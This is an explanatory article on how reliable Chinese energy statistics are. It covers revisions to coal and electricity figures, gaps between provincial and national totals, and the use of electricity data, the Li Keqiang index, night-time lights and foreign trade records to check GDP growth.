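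| Figure | First published | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal use, 2013 (NBS) | 2,475 million tce | about 2,809 million tce | +13.5% |
| Coal supply, 2012 (IEA) | 3,686 million tonnes | 3,917 million tonnes | +6.3% |
| Electricity production, 2011 (IEA) | 4,715.72 TWh | 4,715.76 TWh | +0.001% |
| Electricity generation, 2013 (CEC) | 5,372.1 TWh | 5,372.1 TWh | none |
| Electricity generation, 2014 (CEC) | 5,604.5 TWh | 5,680.1 TWh | +1.35% |
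| Electricity consumption, 2024 (NEA) | 9,852.1 TWh | about 9,874 TWh | +0.2% |

Because the NEA rounds its growth rates, the test cannot detect a change of less than about 5 TWh in the annual total, or an average of a little over half a gigawatt. It also cannot detect a figure that was wrong from the start and never corrected.

### Adding up the sectors

The NEA's sector figures for January to October 2026 are 130.6 TWh for farming, 5,688.6 for industry and construction, 1,782.3 for services and 1,342.7 for households. They add up to the published total of 8,944.2 TWh. The sector figures for October 2026 and for the whole of 2025 also add up to their totals.

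The parts don't always add up to the total in official Chinese figures, and the NBS warns in its annual communiqué that rounding can cause this. When four numbers and their total are rounded separately, the rounded numbers should add up to the rounded total about six times in ten, so three matches out of three are neither suspicious nor reassuring. A mismatch could have exposed a typing error or a careless alteration, but the figures would still add up if an official moved a data centre's electricity from one sector to another, or deleted it from both its sector and the total. Officials would find it harder to get false figures past a comparison of growth rates with old totals, because newspapers and foreign databases already hold last year's figure.

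### Two official series

The NBS publishes electricity generation every month and the NEA publishes consumption. For 2025 the NBS reported 9,715.9 TWh generated, and the NEA reported 10,368.2 TWh used. China normally exports slightly more electricity than it imports, so the other 652 TWh must have come from generators that the NBS series leaves out.

The monthly series covers only what the National Bureau of Statistics' *Energy Production in December 2024* (2025) calls "industrial enterprises above the designated size", which are firms with sales of at least 20 million yuan a year. A solar farm selling power at 0.4 yuan a kilowatt-hour would need to sell 50 million kilowatt-hours a year to qualify, which would take about 37 megawatts of panels at the average output of Chinese solar plants in 2013. Most rooftop systems are far smaller. The yearbook's annual energy tables cover the whole country,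 according to the bureau's *Brief Introduction* to them, so its monthly and annual figures for the same year can differ widely.

Liao's report puts renewable generation in 2025 at 3,990 TWh, or about 38 per cent of all generation, which implies a total of about 10,500 TWh. The larger firms therefore produced a little over 92 per cent of that total.

The omission also affects growth rates. In 2025, generation by larger firms grew by 2.2 per cent and total consumption by 5.0 per cent. If both rates are right, the gap between the series widened from about 370 TWh to 652 TWh. The increase in the gap equals about three-fifths of that year's growth in wind and solar output, so rooftop solar could plausibly explain much of it. An analyst who used the monthly generation series to measure demand would have concluded that demand grew at less than half the reported rate.

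Whether China's electricity generation rose or fell in 2015 also depended on the choice of series. The energy data firm Enerdata used an NBS figure of 5,618 TWh to report that generation fell by 0.2 per cent, the first fall since 1968. The CEC's figure of 5,740 TWh represented a rise of about 1 per cent.

International figures use different definitions. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* puts China's "net" demand in 2025 at just over 9,500 TWh, up 5.1 per cent. It does not define "net", but the 870 TWh difference from the NEA's total is about what one would expect if the IEA excludes line losses and power stations' own use.

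| Series | 2025 | Rooftop solar | Firms' own power stations | Line losses and power stations' own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBS monthly generation | 9,715.9 TWh | Mostly left out | Larger firms only | Included, as part of what generators produce |
| NEA total consumption | 10,368.2 TWh | Included, at least in part | Included | Included |
| IEA net demand | Just over 9,500 TWh | Probably included | Probably included | Probably left out |

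### Electricity without a bill

The argument from metering applies only to electricity that is sold. The amount sold in 2013 can be estimated from the CEC's table for that year. Total consumption was 5,342 TWh, within 0.6 per cent of generation, so the total must include line losses and the power stations' own use. The stations' own use can be estimated from the rate in the same table, 5.05 per cent of their output.

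| Part of total consumption, 2013 | TWh | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by grid companies | 4,518 | 84.6% |
| Lost on the lines | 323 | 6.0% |
| Used by power stations | about 271 | 5.1% |
| Remainder, probably mostly firms' own generation | about 230 | 4.3% |

Many steelworks, aluminium smelters and chemical plants run their own power stations. The grid company's meter at the factory gate records only what the site buys or sells. If a smelter generates 10 TWh and uses all of it, the meter reads zero, and the amount counted in national consumption depends on what the smelter's owner reports. If the remainder's share had stayed at 4.3 per cent, it would have been about 450 TWh in 2025.

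Very small plants were a minor problem in 2013, when thermal stations below 6 megawatts produced only 8 TWh of the 4,222 TWh that the CEC recorded for thermal power. Solar power has since made small generators much more important, as its capacity grew from 16 GW in 2013 to about 1,200 GW at the end of 2025. When a factory uses power from its own rooftop panels, the meter that measures its purchases does not record that power, so statisticians need a reading from the panels or an estimate. According to a note to the CEC's table, its wind and solar figures cover only installations connected to the grid, so they would omit an isolated solar farm that supplies a single site.

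Line losses are an estimate too, because grid companies calculate them by subtracting the electricity they sell from what enters their network. In 2013 they took in 4,841.2 TWh and sold 4,518.0 TWh, which left losses of 323.2 TWh, or 6.68 per cent. Most of this is heat from wires and transformers. The rest includes metering errors, theft and any supply that the companies do not bill. If a grid company agreed to supply a site off the books, the site's consumption would be counted as line losses.

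The loss rate fell from 9.64 per cent in 1978 to 6.52 per cent in 2011, then rose to 6.74 per cent in 2012. The increase of 0.22 percentage points was about 10 TWh of that year's supply, equivalent to a constant draw of 1.1 GW. The agencies also disagree on the amount lost in 2012, which was 301.8 TWh according to the CEC and 289.6 TWh according to the IEA.

Calculating losses by subtraction also makes the national accounts look more accurate than they are. In the National Bureau of Statistics' *Electricity Balance Sheet*, supply and consumption are identical for 1990 and 1995, and they differ by only 0.2 TWh out of 4,194 for 2010. Meters at power stations and at millions of customers' premises, read on different days, are unlikely to agree so closely, so some item in the table, most likely losses, must absorb the discrepancy. After the 2015 revision, the IEA's accounts for 2012 still had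 a statistical difference of 68 million tonnes for coal, or 1.7 per cent of supply, but only 0.5 TWh for electricity, or 0.01 per cent. The coal difference roughly measures how far the data disagree, but the electricity difference is small largely because of how the statisticians calculate it.

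## Gaps between provincial and national totals

Each Chinese province compiles an annual energy balance, and the NBS compiles a national one in the same format. The provincial coal figures should therefore add up to the national figure, but for many years their total was far higher. In 2012 the provinces together reported using 24 per cent more coal than the NBS reported for China. The energy yearbook prints both sets of figures, so anyone who has it can compare them. A mismatch proves that at least one set is wrong but doesn't show which. Before 2015 officials blamed the provinces, and so did several academics.

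### The gap in 2010

Several researchers had examined the gap for the years up to 2004, but few had looked at it since. In 2012, Dabo Guan and colleagues measured the gap in carbon dioxide emissions. They used the 1997 to 2010 energy balance sheets for the country and for thirty provinces (all except Tibet), which list eighteen fuels in physical units. For each fuel, they added what final users burned to what power and heating plants burned, and subtracted what factories used as a raw material. They multiplied the result by an emission factor and by the share of the carbon that oxidizes, then added the emissions from making cement.

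The estimates use the same emission factors for every province and year. Coal differs between provinces, so this is a crude way to estimate any single province's emissions. It suits a comparison of provincial and national totals, however, because an error in the factors affects both, and the gap comes almost entirely from the fuel figures.

China's carbon dioxide emissions in 2010 were 7,693 million tonnes on the national figures and 9,084 million tonnes on the provincial ones. The difference of 1,391 million tonnes, or 18 per cent, was about equal to Japan's annual emissions. Coal accounted for 989 million tonnes of the difference, oil for 172 million, natural gas for 33 million, and coke-oven gas and other fuels for 197 million. In 1997 the two totals had been less than 1 per cent apart. From 1997 to 2010, emissions grew by an average of 7.5 per cent a year on the national figures and 8.5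 per cent on the provincial ones.

In its yearbook, the NBS attributed the gap in total energy, which was 20 per cent in 2010, to the different factors that provinces used to convert fuels into standard coal. Guan and colleagues tested this by comparing tonnes of raw coal, which need no conversion. The provinces reported 3,910 million tonnes and the NBS 3,163 million, a gap of 747 million tonnes, or 24 per cent, that conversion factors could not have caused.

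Coal washing and manufacturing each accounted for 37 per cent of the 747-million-tonne gap, or about 276 million tonnes. Heating plants added 14 per cent. Thermal power stations accounted for only 2 per cent, about 15 million tonnes, although they burn more than two-fifths of China's coal. Power stations are large and few, so provincial and national statisticians had little room to disagree about them, whereas washing plants and factories include many small firms.

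Washing plants remove rock and dust from raw coal and sell the cleaned coal, burning very little themselves. The 276 million tonne difference in coal sent for washing therefore adds to emissions only when customers burn the cleaned coal. This is why the 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide can't be calculated directly from the 747 million tonnes of raw coal.

### The national figure moves

The NBS settled much of the question in 2015, when it raised its own figures after the third economic census. According to Korsbakken and colleagues, it did not revise the provincial figures for 2012 and earlier. The first four rows of the table below show raw coal figures from Guan and colleagues. The rows for 2012 show all coal, with the provincial total calculated from the 24 per cent gap that Korsbakken and colleagues report.

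| Year | Provinces together (million tonnes) | NBS national figure (million tonnes) | Provinces higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3,209 | 2,588 | 24% |
| 2008 (census year) | 3,361 | 2,810 | 20% |
| 2009 | 3,562 | 2,966 | 20% |
| 2010 | 3,910 | 3,163 | 24% |
| 2012, before the 2015 revision | about 4,340 | about 3,500 | 24% |
| 2012, after the 2015 revision | about 4,340 | about 4,100 | about 6% |

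The revision raised the national total for 2012 by about 600 million tonnes, closing most of the 840-million-tonne gap between it and the provincial total. For 2013, the census year, the two totals were almost equal. That means the provincial total can hardly have risen between 2012 and 2013, so the provincial bureaus probably lowered their figures a little too. But the national total had been much less accurate than the provincial one.

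The same thing had happened on a smaller scale after the earlier censuses. Yuru Guan and colleagues calculated China's carbon emissions per dollar of GDP in 2005, the baseline for its climate targets, from each version of the statistics. The national figure was 1.37 kg in the version that followed the first census, 1.44 kg after the second and 1.52 kg after the third. The provinces' figures add up to 1.56 kg, so the national figure went from 12 per cent below the provincial one to less than 3 per cent below it.

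The gap also tended to narrow in census years. Measured in carbon dioxide, it fell from 10 per cent in 2003 to 5 per cent in 2004, the year of the first census. Measured in raw coal, it fell from 24 to 20 per cent in 2008, the year of the second, and almost vanished in 2013, the year of the third. It widened again between censuses. This pattern would be expected if the national survey missed new small firms until a census found them, although there are only three cases.

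In its 2015 revision, the NBS also added the most coal to coal mining and washing and to heavy industry, where the provinces had already recorded it.

Provincial statisticians probably came closer to actual coal consumption because they started from the users, while the NBS started mainly from supply. In 2009 the provinces' own accounts recorded a supply of 2,990 million tonnes of raw coal, within 1 per cent of the NBS figure for national consumption, but they put consumption more than 500 million tonnes higher. Guan and colleagues thought that small mines missing from the statistics might have supplied most of the difference. Many mines and washing plants that the government had ordered to close had since reopened or moved. Output of washed coal grew by an average of 22 per cent a year in western China from 2005 to 2010, against 10 per cent in the east, so coal washing was growing faster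 in the poorer provinces, where the statistics were likely to be weakest.

Korsbakken and colleagues found that the provinces' combined coal use and the national figure grew at similar rates in most years, and concluded that the gap between the two totals was no extra reason to doubt the reported growth in coal use.

### Double counting

By the time of the revision, the only official explanation for the gap that Korsbakken and colleagues knew of was double counting. For example, a cement company based in Hebei might burn 2 million tonnes of coal at a kiln in Shandong. If Hebei's statisticians count all the company's coal and Shandong's count all the coal burned in the province, the provincial total is 2 million tonnes too high, while the national figure is correct.

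Double counting of firms surely happens, but it cannot have produced a gap of 24 per cent, because it should inflate firms' output as well as their fuel use. Guan and colleagues compared the provinces' figures for industrial output in 2010 with the national ones. For cement, pig iron and steel, which are made by large groups with plants in several provinces, the provincial total was only 2 to 3 per cent higher. If double counting had been the main fault, a census should have lowered the provincial figures, but in 2015 the NBS raised the national ones.

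Ma, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining sectoral discrepancies between national and provincial statistics in China*, had already rejected the official explanation. They broke down the gaps in GDP and energy use by sector and found that most of both came from industry. They concluded that neither double counting, nor coverage, nor data collection methods could explain this, and blamed China's institutions instead. In their account, provincial bureaus gather the industrial data, no other department effectively checks it, and too little is published for the public to do so. Provincial leaders compete for promotion on economic growth, so they overstate GDP, starting with industrial output, and then overstate industrial energy use.

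Their explanation fits GDP better than coal. If provincial leaders had invented most of the extra coal, the NBS would have had no reason to add 600 million tonnes to its own figure a year later. The revision is hard to reconcile with their view that coverage could not explain the energy gap. Song himself told AFP in 2015 that the official system had missed many local coal users. Invention by the provinces or double counting could still explain some of the 6 per cent gap that remained for 2012.

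### What the targets rewarded

Officials had reasons both to overstate and to understate energy figures. Growth targets encouraged them to report high GDP, and high energy figures to match. As evidence, Guan and colleagues pointed out that in 2010 the provincial totals exceeded the national figures by about 9 per cent for GDP and, for energy production, by 8 per cent for coal, 9 per cent for crude oil and 28 per cent for natural gas.

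From 2006 each province also had a target for cutting its energy use per unit of GDP, so overstating energy use now made its performance look worse. For example, a province might use 100 million tce to produce 1,000 billion yuan of GDP. If it reports a GDP of 1,050 billion yuan and leaves its energy figure alone, its reported energy use per yuan falls by 4.8 per cent, and its leaders do better on both targets. If it also raises the energy figure by 5 per cent, that reduction disappears. An official who wanted to do well on both targets would therefore exaggerate GDP and report energy use accurately or too low.

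If the targets had been the main influence on the coal figures, the provincial total should have fallen towards the national one after 2006. Instead, it stayed 20 to 24 per cent higher from 2007 to 2010. The targets may have distorted individual returns, but they don't explain the size or direction of the gap. The national target may still have led to under-reporting of coal, and Guan and colleagues cited satellite data to confirm that the official figures were too low.

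The results of the first round of targets look managed. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Indicators of Energy Consumption in the Eleventh Five-year Plan by Region* lists each region's target for 2006 to 2010 and its reported result. The first ten regions in the table all met their targets, four by very small margins.

| Region | Target (cut in energy use per unit of GDP) | Reported cut |
|---|---|---|
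| Shanghai | 20% | 20.00% |
| Liaoning | 20% | 20.01% |
| Jilin | 22% | 22.04% |
| Hebei | 20% | 20.11% |

Four results this close to the target are unlikely to be chance, but the table doesn't show how they came about. A province could have adjusted its figures, ordered factories to stop work in the last months of 2010, or eased off once it had saved enough energy.

Provinces did not always report success. In the National Bureau of Statistics' *Bulletin on Energy Consumption Reduction Rate of Per 10,000 yuan GDP* (2021), energy use per unit of GDP rose in 2020 by 6.89 per cent in Inner Mongolia and by 3.96 per cent in Liaoning, both of which had by then admitted inventing economic figures in earlier years. Beijing reported a fall of 9.18 per cent. Local leaders who could still invent their own energy results would probably not have reported increases like those in Inner Mongolia and Liaoning.

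### The gap after 2013

The 2013 agreement between provincial and national totals did not last. Yuru Guan and colleagues calculated carbon dioxide emissions for 2019 from the provincial statistics and from the national statistics as revised by the NBS after the fourth census. The provincial emissions added up to 10.88 billion tonnes, 11.1 per cent more than the national figure of 9.80 billion. Raw coal accounted for 76.2 per cent of the difference, or roughly 320 million tce at the carbon content they used.

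National and provincial figures show different trends in China's emissions. In the national figures, emissions peaked at 9.53 billion tonnes in 2013, declined for a time and then rose again. The provincial figures show no clear peak, only a short plateau between 2012 and 2016, followed by growth of 3.1 per cent a year.

The provinces' figures had mostly been right before 2015, but that is weaker evidence that they were right this time, because a census had just taken place. The NBS had raised its coal figures by no more than 2 per cent, far too little to close a gap of 11 per cent. Either the fourth census missed a great deal of coal or the provinces' total had become too high, and outsiders cannot tell which from the published totals.

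One of the motives for exaggeration has weakened since then. Starting with the 2019 figures, the NBS and the provincial bureaus have calculated each province's GDP jointly, using a single method, so a province can no longer simply publish its own growth rate. The reform did not cover energy balances, which the provinces still compile. The 11.1 per cent gap may have been measured too early to show any effect on energy reporting, because 2019 was the first year of the new system.

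The gap has nearly closed for at least one fuel, crude oil. In 2010 the provinces' combined output figures exceeded the national figure by 9 per cent. In the 2022 figures that a member of the public queried, the difference was 0.02 per cent. Oil is easier to count than coal because it comes from relatively few large producers.

### Electricity

Yuru Guan and colleagues also reported a mismatch that seems to concern electricity. They reassigned emissions from power and heating plants to the places that used the power and heat. When one province buys electricity from another, the buyer's emissions go up and the seller's go down, so trade within China should cancel out. In the national accounts, the net figure for 2019 was close to zero, at minus 0.009 billion tonnes, but the provinces' figures added up to 0.61 billion. The researchers took this as further proof of a huge gap between China's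 national and provincial energy statistics.

Some of that difference may come from their method, which subtracted exported electricity at the seller's own emission rate but added imported electricity at a national average rate. If a province that runs on hydropower sells 100 TWh to its neighbours, it subtracts almost nothing, while the buyers add 50 million tonnes at an average of, say, half a kilogram per kilowatt-hour. The provinces' total then rises by about that much even if all the electricity data are correct. Coal-burning exporters have the opposite effect, so the net effect is hard to judge. The 0.61 billion tonnes is therefore a poor test of the electricity data, which can be checked directly in kilowatt-hours.

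The financial data company CEIC's *China Electricity Consumption* reprints the China Electricity Council's yearly figure for each of the 31 mainland provinces and regions. Guangdong used the most electricity in 2023, at 850.2 TWh, and Tibet the least, at 13.5 TWh. The 31 figures add up to 9,224.1 TWh.

The NEA initially reported consumption of 9,852.1 TWh in 2024, 6.8 per cent more than in 2023. Allowing for rounding in the growth rate, this implies a national total for 2023 of between 9,220 and 9,229 TWh, with a central estimate of 9,225. The provinces' total therefore differs from the national one by no more than about 5 TWh, or 0.05 per cent, and probably by less than 1 TWh. A gap proportionally as large as the one in coal in 2012 would have been more than 2,000 TWh.

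The 31 provincial electricity totals add up too closely to the national total to be independent estimates. Almost certainly, statisticians either added up the provincial figures to get the national total or divided the national total among the provinces. For coal, the provinces and the central government compiled their totals in different ways, so comparing them exposed an error of hundreds of millions of tonnes. Electricity totals seem to come from a single set of readings. If a grid company left a data centre in Guizhou out of its returns, the site's electricity would be missing from both the Guizhou and national figures, and the provincial figures would still add up to the national total.

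The match between the provincial and national electricity totals rules out some errors. About a fifth of China's electricity crosses a provincial border before anyone uses it. If both the sending and receiving provinces counted this power as their own consumption, the provincial figures would add up to far more than the national total. Companies with plants in several provinces aren't double-counted either, because each meter is in one place. The match also means that provinces can't keep inflated electricity figures while the national total is lower, as they did for years with GDP.

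CEIC also publishes a longer national series, credited to the same council, which puts 2022 consumption at 8,835.8 TWh. The provincial figures add up to less. The 2022 figures for 27 of the 31 provinces total 7,977.1 TWh. The other four, Beijing, Jilin, Shanghai and Shanxi, used 702 TWh between them in 2023. If their use grew at the same rate as the other provinces' that year, the provincial total for 2022 was about 8,634 TWh, and the national series is about 200 TWh, or 2.3 per cent, higher. Even if their use did not grow at all, the difference is 157 TWh.

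Here the national figure is higher than the provinces' total, the opposite of what happened with coal. The most likely explanation is that the longer series follows the yearbook's annual energy balance, which has a wider scope than the monthly consumption figures and may include more of the power that small generators produce and use on site. If so, the gap comes from different definitions, not an error, and appears only when an analyst compares the provinces with the wrong national series. The difference of 200 TWh is still large, equal to a constant draw of about 23 GW, and comparing the provinces' total with the headline total does not reveal it because the two match exactly.

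## The Li Keqiang index and electricity as a check on GDP

Economists have used China's electricity figures mostly to check GDP growth, which they trust less. Statisticians estimate GDP from surveys, company accounts and price indices, while grid companies meter most of the electricity they sell. Factories, shops and offices that produce more usually need more power. If reported GDP grows by 8 per cent in a year when reported electricity consumption barely rises, one of the two figures may be wrong.

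### A remark over dinner

On 12 March 2007 Li Keqiang, then Communist Party secretary of the north-eastern province of Liaoning, had dinner with the US ambassador, Clark Randt. Scoop's *Cablegate* (2007) reprints the embassy's confidential report of the conversation. Liaoning's economy had officially grown by 12.8 per cent the year before, but Li called GDP figures "man-made" and therefore unreliable. He preferred to watch electricity consumption (which had risen by 10 per cent), rail cargo volume and bank lending. He said with a smile that all other statistics were "for reference only".

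Li said he trusted the rail freight and bank lending figures because railways charge by weight and banks charge interest on each loan, so both keep careful count. The cable gives no reason why he trusted the electricity figures, but presumably the same logic applied, because grid companies bill for every kilowatt-hour.

The remark became public in December 2010, when WikiLeaks released the cable. By then Li was vice premier and, according to AFP's *Top Chinese official says some economic data man made* (2010), the likely next premier. The Economist combined his three indicators into a national "Li Keqiang index" because it "thought it would be fun", according to its article *How to measure China's true economic growth* (2023). Economists and investors took the index more seriously. Bloomberg's terminals carry a version of it, and a similar index exists for India.

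Li did not say how to combine the three figures, and the choice of weights can make the same year look like a near-recession or a boom. Suppose that in one year lending grows by 13 per cent, electricity use grows by 1 per cent and rail freight falls by 10 per cent, roughly as happened in 2015. A simple average gives growth of 1.3 per cent. A Bloomberg version with weights of 40 per cent for loans, 40 for electricity and 20 for freight gives 3.6 per cent. Weights of 59, 33 and 8 per cent, which three economists later estimated from satellite images, give 7.2 per cent.

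### Night-time lights

Because China's true growth rate is unknown, a fair test of the indicators needs a measure of activity whose errors are unrelated to theirs. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated*, used the night-time brightness of Chinese provinces recorded by US weather satellites. Weather and ageing sensors distort the satellite readings, while misreporting and the statisticians' methods distort the official figures. If these errors are unrelated, an official indicator can predict light only because both follow real activity. The better an indicator predicts light when the others are held constant, the more weight it should have in an estimate of true growth.

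The economists compared 27 provinces and groups of provinces from 2004 to 2013, using this equation:

log(light) = province constant + year constant + *a* × log(electricity) + *b* × log(freight) + *c* × log(loans) + error

The province constants remove permanent differences, such as Guangdong being brighter than Tibet. The year constants remove whatever affected every province at once, including changes of satellite. A more sensitive satellite made the whole country look brighter in 2010, and swings like that are so large that national light growth does not correlate with official GDP growth. The test therefore measures only whether provinces where an indicator grew faster also brightened faster.

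One extra percentage point of loan growth was associated with 0.275 points of extra growth in night-time light. The figure was 0.153 for electricity and 0.035 for rail freight. Dividing each by their sum, 0.463, gives the weights: 59 per cent for loans, 33 for electricity and 8 for freight. Most of the other indicators that forecasters use, such as retail sales and completed floor space, had no statistically significant link with light, so Li had chosen his indicators well, even if weighting them equally was wrong.

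To turn the weighted index into a growth rate, Clark and colleagues scaled it to match official GDP growth up to 2012, then applied the same scaling to later years. Late 2015 is of interest because the financial press was full of stories about a collapse. The official growth rate for the last quarter of that year was about 6.8 per cent, or 6.6 per cent in the logarithmic units that the paper uses.

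| Gauge | Implied growth | Quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Official GDP | 6.9% | Q3 2015 |
| Barclays and Capital Economics indices | 4.8–5.5% | Q3 2015 |
| Lombard Street index | 3% | Q3 2015 |
| Official GDP (logarithmic) | 6.6% | Q4 2015 |
| Li Keqiang index, equal weights | 6.3% | Q4 2015 |
| Li Keqiang index, weights from night lights | 8.2% (range 7.1–9.2%) | Q4 2015 |
| The same, with GDP as a fourth indicator | 7.2% (range 6.7–9.2%) | Q4 2015 |

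These results indicate that growth had not collapsed and may have been faster than the government said. The evidence for faster growth is much weaker than the evidence against a collapse. Lending grew quickly throughout 2015 while freight slumped, so giving lending 59 per cent of the weight almost guarantees a high estimate. The index is also scaled to official GDP, so if the NBS had overstated growth by two percentage points in every year up to 2012, the index would overstate growth in 2015 by the same amount.

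The test has a particular problem with electricity, because street lamps and shop signs run on it. If people use more electricity for lighting without producing more, both measured electricity use and light rise, which violates the assumption that their errors are unrelated. Clark and colleagues tried corrections for this. The most extreme treats the whole link between electricity and light as a shared error, which turns the coefficient on electricity negative and raises the one on loans. Their data also measure the electricity each province produces, but power sent to another province lights up that province instead, which would bias the result in the opposite direction. Satellite images of light are therefore a poor way to judge the accuracy of the electricity figures.

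Lending came out best, but according to The Economist, Clark and Pinkovskiy later wrote a paper with Jeff Dawson that proposed replacing it with M2, a measure of the money supply, because bank credit figures had failed to capture a government crackdown on lending outside the banks.

### Exports that other countries recorded

When China's economy speeds up, it imports more, and customs offices in the exporting countries record the sales. Beijing does not control these records, so *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel, 2019) used them as a benchmark for 14 Chinese indicators, including GDP.

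Growth in imports follows growth in GDP more closely in countries with good statistics. Among 165 countries, the correlation was nearly 0.8 for those with the best statistical systems and 0.36 for those with the worst. It was above 0.9 for the United States and about 0.6 for China, higher than China's poor rating would predict.

For China, they measured imports by adding up the exports that other countries reported to the mainland and Hong Kong, adjusted for prices, and calculated each quarter's growth from a year earlier. They then removed the long-term trend from every series, leaving only the fluctuations around it. The error in the table below is the typical gap between the actual fluctuations in imports and those predicted from each indicator. They scaled it so that an indicator with no information has an error of about 1 over the whole period. They estimated the relationships on data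 up to 2015 and tested them on data from 2016 to 2018.

| Indicator | Error, 2000–2015 | Error, 2016–2018 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rail freight | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| GDP | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Bank lending | 1.06 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Li's three indicators together | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| All 14 indicators together | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Best eight, without GDP | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

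The combined rows use the first principal component, a weighted average with weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the movement in all the series. The paper tested all 16,383 possible combinations of the 14 indicators. The best was a group of eight, including electricity, rail freight, exports and industrial production, which the paper named the China Cyclical Activity Tracker. GDP was not in the best group of any size except the full set of 14.

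Electricity was the best single indicator, but its margin depends on the years. Up to 2015 its error was far below GDP's. From 2016 to 2018 its error was 0.68, only slightly below the 0.72 for lending, which had explained nothing earlier. *Is China Fudging its Figures?* (Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel, 2015), an earlier version of the study, found that GDP did as well as electricity from 2008 to 2014, with errors of 0.60 and 0.61, and that rail freight did better than both, at 0.54.

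GDP growth had no statistically significant link with imports until around the start of 2008, when a close link abruptly appeared. The authors thought that Chinese officials, already unhappy with their statistics, may have needed better ones to manage the financial crisis. They could not tell whether the earlier figures were manipulated or merely incomplete. In the 2019 version, the link weakens again after 2013, when GDP growth became almost perfectly smooth while imports, electricity and freight kept fluctuating. The authors concluded that much of this smoothness was spurious.

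The test can detect smoothing but not exaggeration. If true growth over four years were 5, 7, 6 and 4 per cent and the NBS reported 7, 9, 8 and 6, the two series would be identical once the trend was removed. Fernald, Malkin and Spiegel noted this limitation in *On the Reliability of Chinese Output Figures* (2013), when they found that Li's indicators and foreign trade data both fitted the official slowdown of 2012. Other methods do point to exaggeration. A study by Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song, cited in the 2019 paper, used value-added tax records to estimate that growth from 2010 to 2016 was 1.8 percentage points a year lower than reported.

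The trade test also supports the direction and timing of changes in the electricity figures up to 2018. If the grid companies or the NBS had invented the ups and downs in electricity use, those movements would not have matched American, European and Japanese customs records. The test does not show whether the level of electricity use is accurate, because it removes the trend from the data, and an omission of the same size every year would not have weakened the match.

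### When electricity and GDP diverge

Heavy industry uses far more electricity for each yuan of output than services do. In the first ten months of 2026, industry and construction used 64 per cent of China's electricity and services 20 per cent, although services produce more than half of GDP. When the mix of industry and services changes, GDP and electricity use can grow at different rates even if nobody falsifies the data. For example, industry might use 80 per cent of an economy's electricity and produce 40 per cent of its GDP, with services accounting for the rest. If industry then grows by 2 per cent and services by 8 per cent, GDP grows by 5.6 per cent and electricity use by only 3.2 per cent.

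Li himself accepted this objection. In 2015, according to the economics blog Econbrowser (2023), he said the index was becoming less representative as services grew, and he proposed a new one based on employment, household income and reductions in energy consumption. Rising energy use, which had raised the old index, would lower the new one. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that China published no monthly data on the growth of services, so the part of the economy that the old index missed was also hard to measure in other ways. A 2015 blog post, *The "Li Keqiang" Index*, adds that coal made up about half of rail freight by weight and generated 70 per cent of electricity, so two of the three indicators depended heavily on the same declining industry.

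The link is usually expressed as the ratio of electricity growth to GDP growth. David Fridley, the Berkeley energy analyst, calculated this ratio for Resilience's *Chinese energy figures suggest much slower growth than advertised*.

| Period | Electricity growth for each 1% of official GDP growth |
|---|---|
| 2005–2013, average | 1.09 |
| 2008 | 0.60 |
| 2014 | 0.51 |
| 2024 | 1.36 |
| 2025 | 1.0 |

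The last two rows are calculated from the NEA's growth rates for electricity consumption (6.8 and 5.0 per cent) and official GDP growth (5.0 per cent in both years).

The low ratios of 2008 and 2014 could reflect smoothed GDP figures or the larger swings of heavy industry. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found that electricity output outgrew GDP from 2001 to 2007, lagged behind it in 2008 and 2009, and outgrew it again in 2010. It concluded that the NBS had understated the slump and then the recovery. But downturns hit electricity-intensive industries such as steel and cement harder than services, so electricity would swing more widely than GDP even if both figures were accurate. The finding that GDP has been too smooth since 2013 gives the Heritage explanation some support, though for later years.

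A single year's ratio is also sensitive to data revisions, and can be even more sensitive to the choice of series. The CEC's later revision of its 2014 generation figure moved that year's ratio by about 0.2. An analyst who used the NBS's monthly generation figure for 2025, which leaves out most rooftop solar, would have calculated a ratio of about 0.4 and might have accused the NBS of doubling the GDP growth rate.

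Electricity consumption can also grow faster than GDP for reasons that have little to do with output. It rises when a family replaces a petrol car with an electric one, or a factory replaces a coal boiler with an electric one, though production may not. Weather also affects consumption. Consumption growth fell from 10.4 per cent in October 2025 to 1.6 per cent in October 2026, a drop far too large to come from the economy alone. The 6.8 per cent rise in 2024 is therefore no evidence that GDP grew by more than the official 5.0 per cent, just as the small rise in 2015 was not enough to prove a slump.

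Officials have also changed the link between electricity use and GDP by cutting actual consumption. The Lowy Institute explains that efforts to meet the national target for energy use per unit of GDP held consumption artificially low in the last quarter of 2010, which made growth a year later look stronger than it was. The published rate for December 2011 appeared to be picking up, but after a rough adjustment, electricity growth that month fell well into single figures. The meter readings may all have been accurate in both years, but they were no longer a good guide to demand.

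### Falling energy use in the late 1990s

The best-known attempt to refute China's GDP figures with energy data came before Li's dinner. In *What is happening to China's GDP statistics?* (2001), Thomas Rawski, an economist at the University of Pittsburgh, pointed out that official GDP had grown by 24.7 per cent from 1997 to 2000 while energy use had fallen by 12.8 per cent, which implied that the energy used per yuan of output had fallen by 30 per cent in three years. In earlier booms in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China itself, he noted, GDP had grown by 22 to 53 per cent over four years and energy use had risen by 20 to 85 per cent.

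Rawski cited other evidence that official growth was overstated. Official figures showed industrial production rising by 10.75 per cent in 1998, although output fell for 53 of 94 major products. They also showed farm output rising in all but one province, despite disastrous floods that year. Domestic air travel grew by only 2.2 per cent, even though airlines cut fares by 30 to 40 per cent. Because air passengers were richer than most people, Rawski took 2.2 per cent as an upper limit for GDP growth that year. His alternative growth rates, which he called "little more than guesses", add up to between a fall of 2.5 per cent and a rise of 7 per cent over the three years.

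Other economists, including Adams and Chen in 1996 and Maddison and Wu in 2007, doubted the official growth figures because energy, steel and cement had grown more slowly than reported GDP. Rawski's paper caused enough argument that Movshuk's *The Reliability of China's Growth Figures* (2002) surveyed the estimates that followed.

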